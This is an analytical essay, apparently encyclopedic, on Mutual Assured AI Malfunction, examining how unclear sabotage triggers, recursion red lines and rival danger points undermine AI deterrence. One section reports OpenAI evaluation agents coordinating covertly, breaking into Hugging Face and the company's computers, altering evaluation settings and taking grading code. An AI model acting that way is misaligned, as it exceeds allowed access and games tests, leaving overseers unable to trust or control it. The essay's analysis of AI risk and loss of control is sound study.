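# Unclear sabotage triggers in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)

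## What is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states developing advanced artificial intelligence. A state might bid for dominance by seeking an AI lead so large that its rivals could no longer resist it. MAIM would deter that state from trying, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) introduced the term. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a supplier of training data. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

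MAIM is mainly a response to the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. International relations scholars share much of the worry. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) name three dangers in a race between the United States and China: that a rival gets there first, that the race sets off a war, and that humans lose control of what they build. MAIM is meant to prevent all three by making the race unattractive. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who works at the research organisation RAND, calls it probably the most widely discussed answer to the problem, but thinks it a bad one. Much of the disagreement concerns a gap in the proposal, which never specifies exactly what a rival would have to do to trigger sabotage.

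### The parts of deterrence

Deterrence means discouraging an act by threatening harm in response. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what this requires. One state, the deterrer, communicates a red line and threatens to respond if another state crosses it. The threat works only if the other state believes that the deterrer is able to respond and willing to do so, even though responding usually hurts the deterrer too. The threatened harm must also outweigh what the other state would gain from the act, and its leaders must be weighing the two. Abecassis adds that nobody should be able to complete the unwanted act without crossing the red line, and that the deterrer must be able to see when it is crossed.

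That analysis uses Taiwan as its example. The United States tries to deter a large Chinese attack on the island with the threat of military intervention and severe economic penalties. It keeps its exact response vague, a policy known as strategic ambiguity, but the implied line is fairly clear because an invasion is hard to mistake for anything else.

A state's trigger is whatever development would actually lead it to sabotage a rival. The trigger becomes a red line only when the state communicates it. It is based on the state's danger point, which is the level or kind of AI development at which its leaders believe the risk has become unacceptable. Two governments watching the same laboratory may have different danger points.

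The cost can come in two forms. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as when a country arms a threatened ally. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure of the act, so that even a successful aggressor ends up worse off. A little notation shows how the two trade against each other. Let G be the value a state places on a successful bid for dominance, s its chance of success, C the cost of trying, and P the punishment it expects. If holding back counts as zero, the bid looks worthwhile when

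sG − C − P > 0

Denial lowers a state's chance of success (s), while punishment raises the penalty it faces (P). For illustration, suppose the prize is worth G = 100, the attempt costs C = 10, and there is no punishment. Sabotage that cuts the chance of success from 60% to 30% still leaves an expected net gain of 20, and the state prefers to hold back only if the chance falls below 10%. If G is 1,000, denial alone works only below 1%. For a large enough prize, sabotage has to be nearly certain to work, or the deterring state has to rely on punishment.

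### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from a state racing toward superintelligence and consider how the race might end for everyone else.

If the state succeeds and keeps control of its AI, superintelligence would speed up all its military research. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage this could bring. The state might be able to subdue its adversaries while their nuclear weapons still protected them from the worst. Or it might gain what they call a strategic monopoly by removing that protection too, for instance by finding every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by building a missile defence good enough to stop a counterattack. According to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), the most plausible path to a strategic monopoly is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research and development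 in which many AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks illustrated the jump in the podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025) with a company that has about 200 researchers and suddenly has 100,000 artificial ones, each working at 100 times human speed.

If the AI instead escapes effective human control, it endangers every state, including the allies of the one that built it. A rival therefore has reason to stop the project whether it expects the builder to keep control of the AI or lose it. A promise to use superintelligence peacefully gives rivals little reassurance, because it doesn't address the risk of losing control.

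The first half of this argument has drawn the most doubt. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that a lead of a few months may never turn into dominance, that a rival could steal the leading model, and that nuclear forces could probably survive an AI-assisted first strike. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, also expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with no single moment at which one country could impose its will. A defender of the proposal, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, replied that the gap in capability matters, not the gap in time, because a few months' lead could mean a very large capability gap once AI research speeds itself up. Nobody can settle this in advance, but deterrence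 depends on what governments believe, and Rendall and colleagues note that even unjustified fears of a disarming strike could make states quick to act in a crisis.

MAIM also depends on rivals being able to sabotage AI projects. Frontier AI needs enormous datacenters that cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Protecting all of this would take years and slow the project down. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues dispute the extent of this vulnerability. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

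The argument for MAIM is that rivals with both the motive and the means will disable a project that frightens them, and that a government that foresees this will not start one. The second step is weaker than it looks. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged, so the threat adds little. In the notation above, the racing state loses only C if sabotage brings no further punishment. MIRI reaches a similar conclusion from the size of the prize, arguing that if success means permanent security and failure means subjugation, mere delay will not deter a determined government. Abecassis also reports that in two tabletop exercises on AI rivalry, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other and both kept going, only more slowly. Abecassis acknowledges that this evidence is thin, but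 it is at least evidence of how people behave when they play the game through.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state bent on racing. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its datacenters, leaving less for research. It might choose slower and less dangerous methods if rivals threatened to sabotage only the most dangerous ones. And if it pressed on through repeated warnings, its rivals would learn that it was bent on racing. A further point in their favor is that MAIM could make restraint safer. The calculation above sets the value of holding back at zero, but a government that fears being overtaken would put it well below zero. A threat of sabotage that also binds the rival would reduce that fear, but only where each side can count on the other being vulnerable.

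### The escalation ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls any act meant to disable a rival's AI project a maiming attack, and it arranges the options on an escalation ladder with five rungs, from the mildest hostile act to the gravest. The first rung is espionage, which disables nothing but lets a state learn what its rival is doing. The second is covert sabotage, which makes the rival's AI worse, ideally without anyone noticing the cause. The third is overt cyberattacks on datacenters or their power supply, where the damage is visible and the target knows it was attacked. The fourth is physical attacks on datacenters. The fifth is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI.

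Escalating one step at a time gives the target a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether a milder action is enough. It also lets a state demonstrate its resolve gradually, which matters because a threat to bomb a datacenter is hard to believe from a government that has never done anything smaller. Hendrycks, in the conversation with Frazier and colleagues, called physical strikes "pretty needless", since cutting the power would be enough. The same reasoning lies behind the proposal that states build datacenters far from cities, which borrows from the Cold War idea of aiming missiles at military bases rather than populations.

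The first four rungs of the ladder are forms of denial because they attack the project itself, while the fifth, broader hostilities, is punishment. MIRI regards the move from denial to punishment as the point where the scheme becomes dangerous, because deterrence scholars generally consider denial more stable, and because doubts about whether sabotage can stop a project push a deterring state toward the top of the ladder.

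The bottom of the escalation ladder is also unclear. The commenter who defended the proposal suggested that stealing a rival's model is arguably a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. But theft would leave the danger of losing control of AI unchanged, or double it.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM relies on preemption, whereas MAD relies on retaliation. Under MAD, a country that suffers a nuclear attack can still destroy the attacker with its surviving forces, and because both sides can do this, neither attacks first. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival has a working superintelligence, because afterwards it might be unable to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also set it a lower standard of success, since it only needs to hold for some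 years, until states can agree on something they can verify.

Mazarr thinks this difference completely undermines the analogy. Peace in the Cold War held because striking first was futile, and in Mazarr's view a doctrine of striking first "inverts the true logic" of MAD. Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that stabilized nuclear deterrence and ask whether MAIM has a counterpart to each.

| Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
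|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable red line | No equivalent moment; a state can advance in steps so small that none clearly crosses a line ("salami slicing") |
| The victim sees the missiles coming | Developers may conceal projects, and outsiders may misjudge what an AI can do |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI-enabled attacks could imitate another country's methods |
| The means to retaliate survive a first strike | Uncertain |
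| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Uncertain; the target may rebuild or move its computing elsewhere |
| Weapons stay inert until someone launches them | AI systems might escape control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Governments do not yet think in these terms |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such lists judge MAIM by the standards of a different kind of deterrence. If sabotage comes first, no one needs a force that can survive an attack and retaliate. No one needs to identify the saboteur either, because a project that is likely to fail is unattractive whoever makes it fail.

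The reply seems right about surviving forces but only half right about attribution. Denial can be anonymous, but the lower rungs of the ladder are also meant to serve as warnings, and an anonymous warning is easy to misread as an accident or the work of a third country. The reply doesn't weaken the first two rows of the table, which matter more under preemption than under retaliation because a government that preempts is acting on its own estimate of where someone else's research is heading, rather than responding to something that has happened to it.

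### Forecast or policy?

Critics also had trouble telling whether *Superintelligence Strategy* was predicting this behaviour or recommending it. Its abstract says that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI powers. A few lines later, the executive summary says only that states are "approaching" such a dynamic, and the paper goes on to propose measures for keeping it stable. In a list of answers to likely questions, the paper says that it describes attacks on AI projects and does not advocate them. Yet *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which shares authors with the paper and ran in TIME the week it appeared, says that the United States "must make clear" that a destabilizing project by a rival "will provoke retaliation". This advice to a government helps explain why critics judged MAIM as a theory of retaliation, a reading that Hendrycks and Khoja rejected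 six months later.

Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurs a descriptive claim with a recommendation, and the commenter conceded that this "could have been clearer". According to the commenter, the descriptive claim is that states can watch and cripple each other's large AI projects and have strong reasons to do so when a rival pulls far ahead or seems likely to lose control. The recommendation is that states should keep things that way by leaving datacenters exposed, accepting some transparency, and talking to each other about what they would not tolerate.

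The claim that MAIM describes the present is right about vulnerability to sabotage but wrong about deterrence. Hendrycks told Frazier in March 2025 that the paper described "where the world might be at later", and that he was not claiming Chinese officials were thinking this way. About a year later, Mazarr found that neither government yet seemed to see the contest this way, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. States are not deterred by a threat that no one has made and no one expects. As a recommendation, MAIM is harder to limit to deterrence than its proponents would like, because a credible threat requires the will to act on it. Anyone who advises a government to threaten sabotage credibly is therefore advising it to be ready to carry the sabotage out.

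What counts as a trigger also depends on whether MAIM is read as a forecast or a policy. In a forecast, the trigger is whatever frightens a rival government enough to act, which analysts can only try to guess. A policy requires officials to choose a line, tell the other side what it is, and be able to recognise when the other side crosses it.

MAIM depends on what counts as a "destabilizing AI project". The phrase cannot cover every dangerous project. Hendrycks said in a podcast that an AI with expert skill in virology would alarm the great powers chiefly because terrorists might use it, which gives them a reason to cooperate, whereas an AI that made the oceans transparent and exposed nuclear submarines could be a reason for sabotage. Too narrow a definition could let a state reach dominance without triggering a response, while too broad a definition would make ordinary commercial AI a target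 and leave a cautious government no way to keep itself safe. MIRI calls the lack of clear lines that a rival could monitor the major issue with MAIM as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it. They did recognize the difficulty. In a table that separates "tame" technical tasks from "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and can get new complications from each attempted solution, they list preparing cyberattacks on datacenters as tame and defining the thresholds for escalation as wicked.

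## What would set off sabotage under the proposal?

Hendrycks and colleagues never settle on one description of the trigger. *Superintelligence Strategy* and later defences of it give five: a "destabilizing" AI project, an aggressive bid for dominance, a project that a rival believes to be an unacceptable risk, a list of critical capabilities, and an intelligence recursion. These descriptions cover different projects, which had begun to matter by late 2026 because the leading laboratories fitted some descriptions better than others.

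### What each wording tracks

"Destabilizing" is the vaguest of the five. It describes an effect on relations between states, so a government has to decide what would upset the balance before it can apply the word. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast destabilizing projects with datacenters that merely run consumer services, but the same chips can do both jobs. Their appendix proposes measuring progress on MAIM by counting the software flaws that a state could use to disable a major AI project. That count would measure how ready the state is to attack, but it would not help the state decide when to attack.

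The other four wordings are more definite. An intelligence recursion is an activity, and it is under way only if AI systems are designing their successors on their own. The critical capabilities concern what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. A bid for dominance depends on the gap between rivals, since no state can dominate another that is keeping up. "Unacceptable risk" is a judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage "if any rival believes" that its project poses such a risk, so the rival's belief is enough, even if it is mistaken.

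In trying to work out where the red line lies, MIRI cites the paper's list of three capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research and development. But Hendrycks and colleagues give this list in answer to a question about what "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) means, and they offer it as a guide to policy in general. A separate table in the paper matches threats with responses. It lists nonproliferation as the response to terrorism, which is the main worry about virology, and deterrence as the response to destabilizing superweapons and to losing control of a recursion. Virology is therefore probably not a trigger. Hacking would be one only if it amounted to a superweapon, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure.

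A "bid" for dominance also implies an aim, not only a gap between rivals. In one scenario that Hendrycks and colleagues sketch, the United States launches a crash programme to build superintelligence and keeps control of its recursion, but gets no superweapon from it. Beijing still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation, though the balance of power hardly moves. A private company could also pull far ahead by selling good products, leaving a rival state facing the same gap that a successful bid would create, even though the company's government had made no bid.

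An "unacceptable" risk could mean very different probabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They want AI developers to stay near that figure, but fear that officials in a race would tolerate a risk of 10% or more, which is over 30,000 times higher.

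### The level of AI and the gap between rivals

The commenter who defended MAIM against Wildeford and Delaney argued that only a rival's lead, rather than any absolute level of capability, endangers a state. If the United States and China could be confident of staying close in capability, neither would have much reason to sabotage the other, however capable their systems became.

A recursion could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose a rival is six months behind, which is roughly where Wildeford and Delaney placed China in 2025, and the leader begins a recursion that makes progress ten times as fast as usual. By the time the rival reaches the same starting point six months later, the leader has made what would ordinarily be 60 months of progress. The gap in capability has grown from six months to five years.

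If both states begin recursion on the same day, both have crossed a line that forbids it, but the gap between them stays at zero.

The following cases each meet some of the wordings and fail others.

| Case | Recursion (activity) | Critical capability | Large gap between rivals | Unacceptable risk (judgment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state with no lead fully automates its AI research and neglects safeguards | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if rivals fear a loss of control |
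| A state with a large lead keeps human researchers in charge | No | Probably | Yes | Yes, if rivals fear domination |
| Two states develop expert AI hackers at the same time | No | Yes | No | Depends on the rival |
| Rival states jointly supervise a slow recursion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A state starts building a vast underground datacenter | No | No | Not yet | Perhaps |

The reckless project with no lead gives a rival only one of the two motives for sabotage, because the rival has a good deal to fear from the project's failure but nothing to fear from its success. The well-controlled project with a large lead is more awkward for both MIRI's critics and MAIM's defenders. A government that had announced recursion as its only red line would have to either fall further behind or attack a project that had not crossed that line.

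The jointly supervised recursion comes from the conclusion of *Superintelligence Strategy*, where Hendrycks and colleagues look forward to a time when relations have improved and states can slowly develop a superintelligence together, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreed division of the benefits. Whether a recursion triggers sabotage therefore depends on how fast it is and who is supervising it. The underground datacenter comes from the commenter, who suggested that a state could threaten to maim a project that tried to build one. The project would then be sabotaged for trying to escape sabotage, before it had made any advance in AI.

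### The recursion line

Critics complained that MAIM has no red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja responded by pointing to recursion, in which AIs engineer the next generation of AIs by themselves. If a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were doing this, they write, disruption "would clearly be warranted". They reject "AGI" as a threshold because the term has too little meaning to shape what a rival expects. Of the five wordings, recursion is the best candidate for a red line because people could in principle observe it, and it is a plausible route to both dominance and a loss of control.

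Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an AI that does world-class AI research at about 100 times the pace of a human. Ten thousand copies of it would nominally do the work of a million researchers. They point out that even if overall progress sped up only tenfold, rather than a millionfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

One reason for the difference between a million and ten appears in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the developer of the Claude models uses them in its own research. It applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, according to which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Let f be the share of research time that AI takes over, and suppose generously that AI does its share instantly. Then

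speedup = 1 / (1 − f)

If AI takes over half the work, research goes twice as fast. At 80% it goes five times as fast, at 90% ten times, and at 95% twenty times. The tenfold speedup in the example therefore happens while people still do a tenth of the work, before AI reaches the full autonomy that defines the line.

### Salami slicing in AI research

A government could get around a recursion line by salami slicing, which means advancing in steps that are each too small to provoke a response. It might also do this by accident. MIRI points out that each new generation of models helps AI researchers a little more than the last, so the speedup increases gradually.

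A laboratory might let AI write its code, then also run its experiments, then choose which experiments to run, and finally propose the problems. People might check every result at first and later only a sample. Each step saves time and resembles the one before it, so a rival that tolerated one would struggle to explain why the next deserved sabotage. The last human might stay on for years as a formality. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this danger in military command, where a "human in the loop" can end up reflexively clicking "accept".

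The trigger is also unclear because people mean different things by handing research over to machines. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement "without human oversight". Hendrycks and colleagues define a recursion as "fully autonomous" research. A laboratory that automated all of its research but still watched it closely would meet their definition, but might not be doing what Kaplan warns against. If it instead kept a few human researchers who no longer understood what the machines were doing, it would lack the oversight Kaplan requires, yet its research might not count as fully autonomous. Hendrycks and colleagues add that meaningful human inspection would slow a recursion greatly. If so, there is some reason to doubt a project that claims close oversight while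 still moving at ten times the old pace.

A state could instead set the trigger at the capability that makes the activity possible. MIRI considers this option and finds that it creates other problems. AI tends to improve broadly, so a developer trying to build the best programming model will probably also build a better AI researcher. A threshold based on research ability would therefore cover ordinary products. Developers also cannot predict very well what their next model will be able to do. And a model's abilities can keep growing after training as people give it better tools and further instruction, so a system that was below the threshold may cross it months later.

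### How close had AI research come by late 2026?

Anthropic's figures show how far this gradual automation had gone. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Staff on its research teams estimated in March that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. None of these figures measures f in the formula above, because writing code is only part of research.

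Claude was also taking over some of the research. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

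AI remained weakest at choosing problems. Anthropic names research taste as an area of human advantage, and *IdeaTaste* (2026) supports this. It compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that human researchers went on to publish. The agents fell well short, though they were better at finding the directions a field would take than at turning these into concrete approaches. Taste is hard to measure, however, partly because researchers disagree about it. Anthropic asked AI safety researchers to judge research proposals for a benchmark called TASTE, and it estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time.

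On this evidence, Anthropic had not begun a recursion in the strict sense. Whether it had the capability for autonomous research is less clear, since its agents could carry out most of a project that someone else had chosen. A rival could not judge the gap from these figures without knowing what its own laboratories were doing with comparable tools. Anthropic considers it likely that AI will automate much of the remaining work while people still set the direction, and that companies of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A country whose companies reached that point first could gain an enormous lead without starting a recursion in that strict sense.

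#### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests a narrower skill, how well an AI designs experiments and interprets the results when given a research problem. Its eight tasks are typical of work at leading laboratories. In each, the model under test describes experiments in words, and a second AI, the same for every participant, writes the code and runs them. The model can use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

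The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, meaning it reached the same score in less than half the computing time. It also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. This measure of efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. If one model designs the experiments and another carries them out, people contribute only the problem and the scoring. The tasks favour AI, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and results that are easy to check.

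This comes close to meeting the capability wording. It does not meet the recursion wording, because nobody in the study let AI choose its own problems or build its own successor. A test of individual models is also weak evidence about the gap between states. Even a precise red line could have been disputed here. Suppose a state had promised sabotage once an AI became twice as efficient as the best human expert. The estimate for Opus 5.5 is above that, but its margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the two sides could disagree from the same table about whether the AI had crossed the line.

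Governments could also disagree about how fast AI was approaching the line, because one that tracked efficiency would see an emergency where one that tracked final scores would see steady progress. Efficiency that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year. But when Jaffe and Sherburn looked at final scores, ignoring how much computing each model had used, they found no acceleration. Final scores had doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, which is less than twofold growth a year.

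#### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first and largest stage of its training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), so that developers could use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. The evaluation group METR analysed the figures, which cover 13 models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen roughly seven times as fast since February, by about 0.156 a year.

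Sevenfold is close to the tenfold speedup in the recursion example, so a worried government might conclude that a recursion had started. But loss measures how much a model has improved, not whether people or AI did the research. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as something known to be true. A rival that took the sharp fall in loss as its trigger could have sabotaged OpenAI for applying a backlog of human research.

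Loss is also an incomplete guide to capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, largely because o3 had received much more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. The sudden change in loss does not show up in two broader indices of capability. To explain this mismatch, METR offered the hypothesis on 5 December that models differ in how well they use extra output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The acceleration is therefore at most weak evidence for a recursion, though it is better evidence of growing capability. It bears on the gap only if a rival has comparable figures for its own models, but it could reasonably raise anybody's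 estimate of the risk.

#### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI also reported a breach of its own infrastructure on 19 July, during evaluations called ExploitGym. By OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents built on the work of others to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

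The agents were taking a test, not designing their successors, so this was not a recursion, though a thousand of them working together on research computers might look like one to an outside observer. The incident did not widen the gap between the United States and China either. The agents plainly had some of the hacking ability on the list of critical capabilities, but breaking into one company falls far short of disabling a country's infrastructure.

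The incident best fits the wording "unacceptable risk". If a leading developer could not keep its agents inside a test, a foreign government could reasonably ask what would happen in a real recursion. Like the reckless project in the table above, the incident is alarming for reasons unrelated to a bid for dominance. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026) that the state had sued the company. An episode like this could trigger sabotage if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a rival's belief is enough, but it falls far short if the trigger is recursion.

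### How much time would the line leave?

A red line is useful only if crossing it leaves rivals enough time to respond. MIRI warns that a recursion might happen too quickly for anyone to identify it and act, and says that waiting for one is "as late in the game as one could possibly react". Hendrycks and Khoja understand Abecassis to put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at days to weeks. They answer that most projections put it at months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time.

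Suppose a rival needs one month to notice the recursion, another to decide what to do, and a third for its sabotage to take effect. If superintelligence is a year away, the rival can still stop the project, and has time to try milder sabotage first. But at ten times the ordinary pace, the leader will have made two and a half years of progress in those three months. If superintelligence is three weeks away, the project finishes before the rival notices the recursion.

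Hendrycks and Khoja need a recursion to be fast, but slow enough to interrupt. Earlier in the same essay, they argue that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage "only shortly after" it turns to machine-speed research, which is why a rival a few months behind should be afraid. The two claims can both be true, but only within a limited range of speeds. If the recursion took a year, the rival would have little time to catch up with a competitor moving ten times as fast, but a fairly long time to damage a datacenter. If it took several years, a rival six months behind could start its own recursion long before the leader finished, and might prefer that to sabotage. If it took a few weeks, the rival wouldn't have time to do either.

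Nobody has observed a full recursion, so projections of its speed rest on models of how AI research responds to more and better labour. These projections are sensitive to their inputs. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own estimate of AI's progress into one existing forecast, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, but a government's analysts would have to make similar guesses.

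A government that expects a recursion to take months to reach superintelligence has reason to keep it as a red line, provided that it can tell when the recursion begins. Salami slicing makes that harder because research that becomes autonomous gradually has no clear starting point, and officials lose time to act while they argue over whether it is "fully" autonomous. Hendrycks and Khoja allow that a recursion may be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line. In that case, they say, inspections and other forms of transparency could help states commit to earlier lines with wider margins.

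A government that expects to have only days or weeks to respond cannot wait for a rival to cross the red line. It would have to act while people were still in charge of the research, based on what the AI seemed able to do or what the developer seemed about to try. Its real trigger would then come earlier than the red line it had announced, and it could attack a rival that had carefully stayed behind that line.

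## Who decides that the line has been crossed when rivals disagree about the danger?

Under MAIM, each rival decides for itself, since any rival's belief that the risk is unacceptable is enough to trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise write that projects are disrupted "whenever a rival perceives them as imminent threats". The state that would carry out the sabotage therefore decides both what counts as too dangerous and whether the evidence shows that a project meets that standard. It would probably do this in secret, and the target could not appeal. No court can force a great power to submit such a dispute to it. The UN Security Council can authorise the use of force, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto its doing so.

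A state deciding whether a rival has crossed the line also has a stake in the answer. If it has its own AI industry, it gains when a competitor's project breaks down, even if the project was safe. But fear of retaliation gives it some reason not to decide lightly that the line has been crossed.

The word "any" makes the standard stricter than it first appears. If several states are able to sabotage a project, the project is safe only while it stays below the lowest of their danger points:

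trigger = min(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ)

Adding another state that could carry out sabotage can lower the threshold for an attack but never raise it. It also adds another chance of error. Suppose five states each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmless project unacceptable. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one state makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Real governments share some intelligence and many assumptions, so the chance would be lower, though still at least 10%.

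A state that is losing the race may well set the lowest threshold for danger. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, an analysis of strikes on AI infrastructure, uses China as its example of a state that might consider such strikes, because the United States has so much more computing power, but applies the reasoning to any state that is not in the lead.

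### A project at step six

On a hypothetical scale of research automation, 0 means people do all the work of AI research and 10 means an intelligence recursion is under way. At step 5 AI runs experiments that people have chosen, at step 6 it also chooses the experiments, and at step 7 it starts to propose the problems. State A puts the danger point at 7 and State B puts it at 5. If B sabotages A's project at step 6, A's leaders see an unprovoked attack on research that was not yet dangerous, while B's leaders see self-defence against a project that had already passed the danger point.

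The two governments can disagree about the danger even if both are honest and well informed. Suppose their scientists agree on how likely each outcome is if A lets its project reach a given step.

| Step | A loses control | A keeps control and gains dominance | Total risk to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| 5 | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| 6 | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| 7 | 12% | 30% | 42% |

Suppose also that each government will tolerate a risk to itself of up to 10%. A doesn't count its own dominance as a danger, so it looks only at the chance of losing control, which passes 10% at step 7. B has to fear both A's dominance and a loss of control, and their combined chance passes 10% at step 5. The two governments agree on every number in the table and on how much risk is too much. They disagree because A's success would threaten only B, and better intelligence or more research would not narrow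 the gap between steps 5 and 7.

The threat of sabotage matters most at steps 5 and 6. Below step 5, nobody objects to the project. From step 7 on, A has its own reasons to stop, although it might continue if it feared being overtaken. At steps 5 and 6, only B's threat holds A back, and A thinks that threat is unjustified.

If B has announced that it will act at step 5, A has fair notice. A can stop at step 4, giving up two steps it considers safe, or carry on, in which case it can't claim to be surprised if B acts. But the announcement doesn't show that step 5 is the right threshold, and A can still ask what entitles B to set limits on research inside A's borders.

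If B has stayed silent, A discovers the line by being sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this as the worst case and say that early escalations would then serve as "a message that a line has been crossed". But if B sabotages A's project at step 6, A learns only that B's danger point is step 6 or lower. A could retreat to step 5 and still be over the line. If B then sabotages the project again, A may conclude that B wants to cripple A's AI industry at any level.

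B might also announce 5 and not be believed. A has good reason for doubt, because B would benefit if A stopped early and could announce 5 even if its real danger point were 8. Say that steps 5 and 6 are worth 20 to A if nobody interferes, that sabotage would cost it 50, and that A puts the chance of sabotage at p. A carries on if

20(1 − p) − 50p > 0

which holds whenever p is below about 29%. An A that sees a 10% chance of sabotage expects to gain 13 and goes ahead, and B then does what it said it would. A's mistake was about B's resolve, and the two governments still disagree about the danger exactly as they did before. Other countries would probably have more sympathy for B here than if it had given no warning. But a government can keep an unreasonable promise as easily as a reasonable one, and B would have given the same fair warning if it had announced step 2.

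A state may also set a lower danger point for its rival than for itself. In *Red Lines*, a study of Chinese AI published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) argues that the most significant risks of Chinese systems come from the political system that builds them. In his view, a Chinese AI that could run a cyber campaign on its own would threaten the United States "regardless of whether an American system is better". An American government that agreed might put the danger at step 5 for a Chinese project and step 8 for an American one, while Beijing did the reverse. If both projects were then at step 6, each government would think that only its rival had crossed the line, and each could sabotage the other in what it believed was self-defence.

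### Who is the aggressor?

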